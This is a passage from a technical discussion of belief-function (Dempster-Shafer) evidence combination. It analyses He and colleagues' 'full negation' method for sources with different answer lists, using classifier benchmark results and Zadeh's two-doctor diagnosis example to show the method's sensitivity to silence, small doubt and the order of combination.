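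Setosa now has a plausibility of 0.90, against 0.20 for virginica and 0.08 for versicolor. Dubois and Prade's rule also gives setosa 0.90 but leaves versicolor at 0.82, because it keeps the second classifier's top-ranked species in the union. Full negation makes better use of the evidence here, because the second classifier never compared the flower with a setosa and can only show that the flower looks less like a virginica than a versicolor.

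The doctors meet the criterion as well, since {meningitis} overlaps neither of the second doctor's focal sets. The first doctor's live answers are meningitis and tumour, and the second's are concussion and tumour:

| First doctor | Second doctor | Intersection | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not tumour: {meningitis, concussion} | Not tumour: {meningitis, concussion} | {meningitis, concussion} | 0.9801 |
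| Not tumour: {meningitis, concussion} | Not concussion: {meningitis, tumour} | {meningitis} | 0.0099 |
| Not meningitis: {concussion, tumour} | Not tumour: {meningitis, concussion} | {concussion} | 0.0099 |
| Not meningitis: {concussion, tumour} | Not concussion: {meningitis, tumour} | {tumour} | 0.0001 |

No mass is left on the empty set, so normalisation changes nothing. The result is close to Dubois and Prade's, but the plausibility of tumour is 0.0001 instead of about 0.02.

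These are the same masses that Janez and Appriou obtained from minimum commitment in 1996 for sources with different lists. The operation is also the same, because denying a source's other live answers amounts to adding every answer missing from its list. He et al. add a way to infer the lists from the masses, which is useful when nobody recorded the lists.

### Results with partial lists

He and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets, of irises, wheat seeds and wines, each with three classes. They split the training data so that one part contained the first class and half of the second, and the other part contained the rest of the second class and the third. Within each part, every measured attribute gave a mass function, and Dempster's rule combined these into one. The compared methods then combined the two parts. The figures are percentages of test cases classified correctly:

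| Method | Iris | Seeds | Wine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Yager | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Smets | 33.3 | 21.4 | 27.8 |
| Jiang and Zhan | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| ETV-MSIF, a 2025 averaging method | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Full negation | 93.3 | 83.3 | 86.1 |

Dempster's rule labelled every iris as versicolor, as expected from the opening example. Yager's rule did too, because it moves the conflict to the whole frame, where it favours no species, so the small mass left on versicolor determines the label. The averaging method and full negation both classified every setosa and versicolor correctly, but averaging got none of the virginicas right, while full negation got 80% of them.

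The results in the full negation row come from picking the class with the highest plausibility. In a separate cross-validation on the seeds, this method gave 86.7% accuracy, while picking the focal set with the highest mass gave 70.5%. The mass often lies on a pair of classes, in which case the second method chooses between them at random.

The gap between full negation and the older rules is real, but it is little evidence of how full negation compares with the methods most similar to it. Dempster's rule could only select the shared class, so it was bound to score near one third. A comparison with minimum commitment or a method from waste-sorting research would have been more informative.

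That research, *SVM classifier fusion using belief functions* by Lachaize, Le Hégarat-Mascle and colleagues, used classifiers that each distinguish two materials. *Pairwise classifier combination using belief functions* had proposed treating each such classifier's output as conditional on the answer being one of its two classes, then searching for the overall mass function most consistent with all the outputs. Instead of searching, Lachaize and colleagues took the simpler step of adding every class outside a classifier's pair to each of its focal sets, then combining the results conjunctively. This is the same operation as in full negation, except that the lists are known.

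With nine classes of plastic, paper and cardboard, their method classified 89.8% of pixels correctly. The search reached 88.8% but took much more computing time, and simple voting reached 86.9%. Treating a missing class as unknown is justified here, because a classifier trained on two plastics has no evidence about cardboard. *Combination of Classifiers With Different Frames of Discernment Based on Belief Functions* likewise maps different lists of classes to a common list before combining the classifiers.

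### When a zero means "no"

A doctor's list of possible answers is harder to establish than a classifier's. The version of Zadeh's case used by He and colleagues gives both sources the same three answers. The transformation still treats each answer with zero mass as one the source never considered, because the criterion and the live answers depend only on the focal sets.

Suppose the first doctor considered concussion and ruled it out after an examination, while the second never thought of meningitis. Only the second doctor's masses should then change, to 0.99 on {meningitis, concussion} and 0.01 on {meningitis, tumour}. Combining them with the first doctor's original masses gives meningitis 0.9999. Full negation ignores the first doctor's examination and leaves meningitis and concussion equally plausible.

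It also rewards silence. Suppose the first doctor moves 0.01 from meningitis to concussion, leaving 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on meningitis, concussion and tumour. Concussion is now one of the first doctor's live answers, so support for meningitis counts against it. After normalisation, meningitis gets 0.99 and concussion 0.01. The first doctor has become slightly more favourable to concussion, and its plausibility has fallen from 0.99 to 0.01. (The conflict mass here is also 0.01, although He and colleagues state as a theorem that the transformed sets always overlap.)

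The criterion can stop applying just as suddenly. If both doctors leave a millionth of their mass on Θ, every focal set overlaps at least one other and the method returns to Dempster's rule. This small admission of doubt should make the combination safer, but it raises the mass on tumour from 0.0001 to 0.98, the result the method was meant to prevent.

An analyst also cannot skip the criterion, as He and colleagues suggest. If a pathologist is certain of hepatitis and a scan supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis", Dempster's rule correctly keeps hepatitis certain. Pooling the answers that each source still allows, without applying the criterion, would add cirrhosis to the pathologist's set, and hepatitis would no longer be certain.

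Because each combination may or may not trigger the transformation, the order of sources matters too. Take the two doctors and the scan that gives 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to Θ:

| Order of combination | Belief in meningitis |
| --- | --- |
| The two doctors, then the scan | 0.90 |
| First doctor and scan, then second doctor | 0.01 |
| Second doctor and scan, then first doctor | above 0.9999 |

He and colleagues chose Dempster's rule for the last step partly because it is associative, but the method as a whole is not.

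All these problems come from guessing the lists. An analyst who asks the doctors which diseases they considered can apply the same operation without the criterion and use the flags to record the answers. A doctor who excluded both concussion and tumour denies both, while one who only compared meningitis with a tumour denies the tumour and says nothing about concussion.

### A disease that no source names

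If the patient has a brain abscess, these choices lead to very different plausibilities:

| What each doctor's masses record | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Unlisted abscess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The favoured disease, with Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flagged denials, covering the other doctor's diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Flagged denials of live rivals only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1 |
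| Full negation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The last two rows use the same denials. He and colleagues limit the list to answers that at least one source supports, whereas Skau and colleagues leave it open. Full negation therefore gives abscess a plausibility of 0 if neither doctor mentions it, even if the analyst has listed it, although it treats one doctor's silence about a disease as ignorance. The classification tests could not reveal this exclusion because every test case belonged to a class in at least one of the two training sets.

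The late scan, which gives 0.999 to abscess and 0.001 to tumour, makes the difference clearer. Under the third row's denials, every focal set from the doctors already includes abscess, so the scan's support for it is kept in full. Belief in abscess is at least 0.999, and nobody has to consult the doctors again. Full negation adds abscess to Ω once the scan supports it, but also assumes that the scan had no bearing on meningitis or concussion. Belief in abscess is therefore only 0.0001, and all three diseases have plausibilities of about 0.99 or more.

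Until such a scan arrives, an open list offers little guidance. In the third row, abscess and every other disease that nobody mentioned have a plausibility of 1 because no source has denied them. *Combination of classifiers with incomplete frames of discernment* describes a progressive method meant to identify the specific class of objects that fit none of the listed classes. The doctors would need a further examination to identify the disease, since their denials only rule diseases out.
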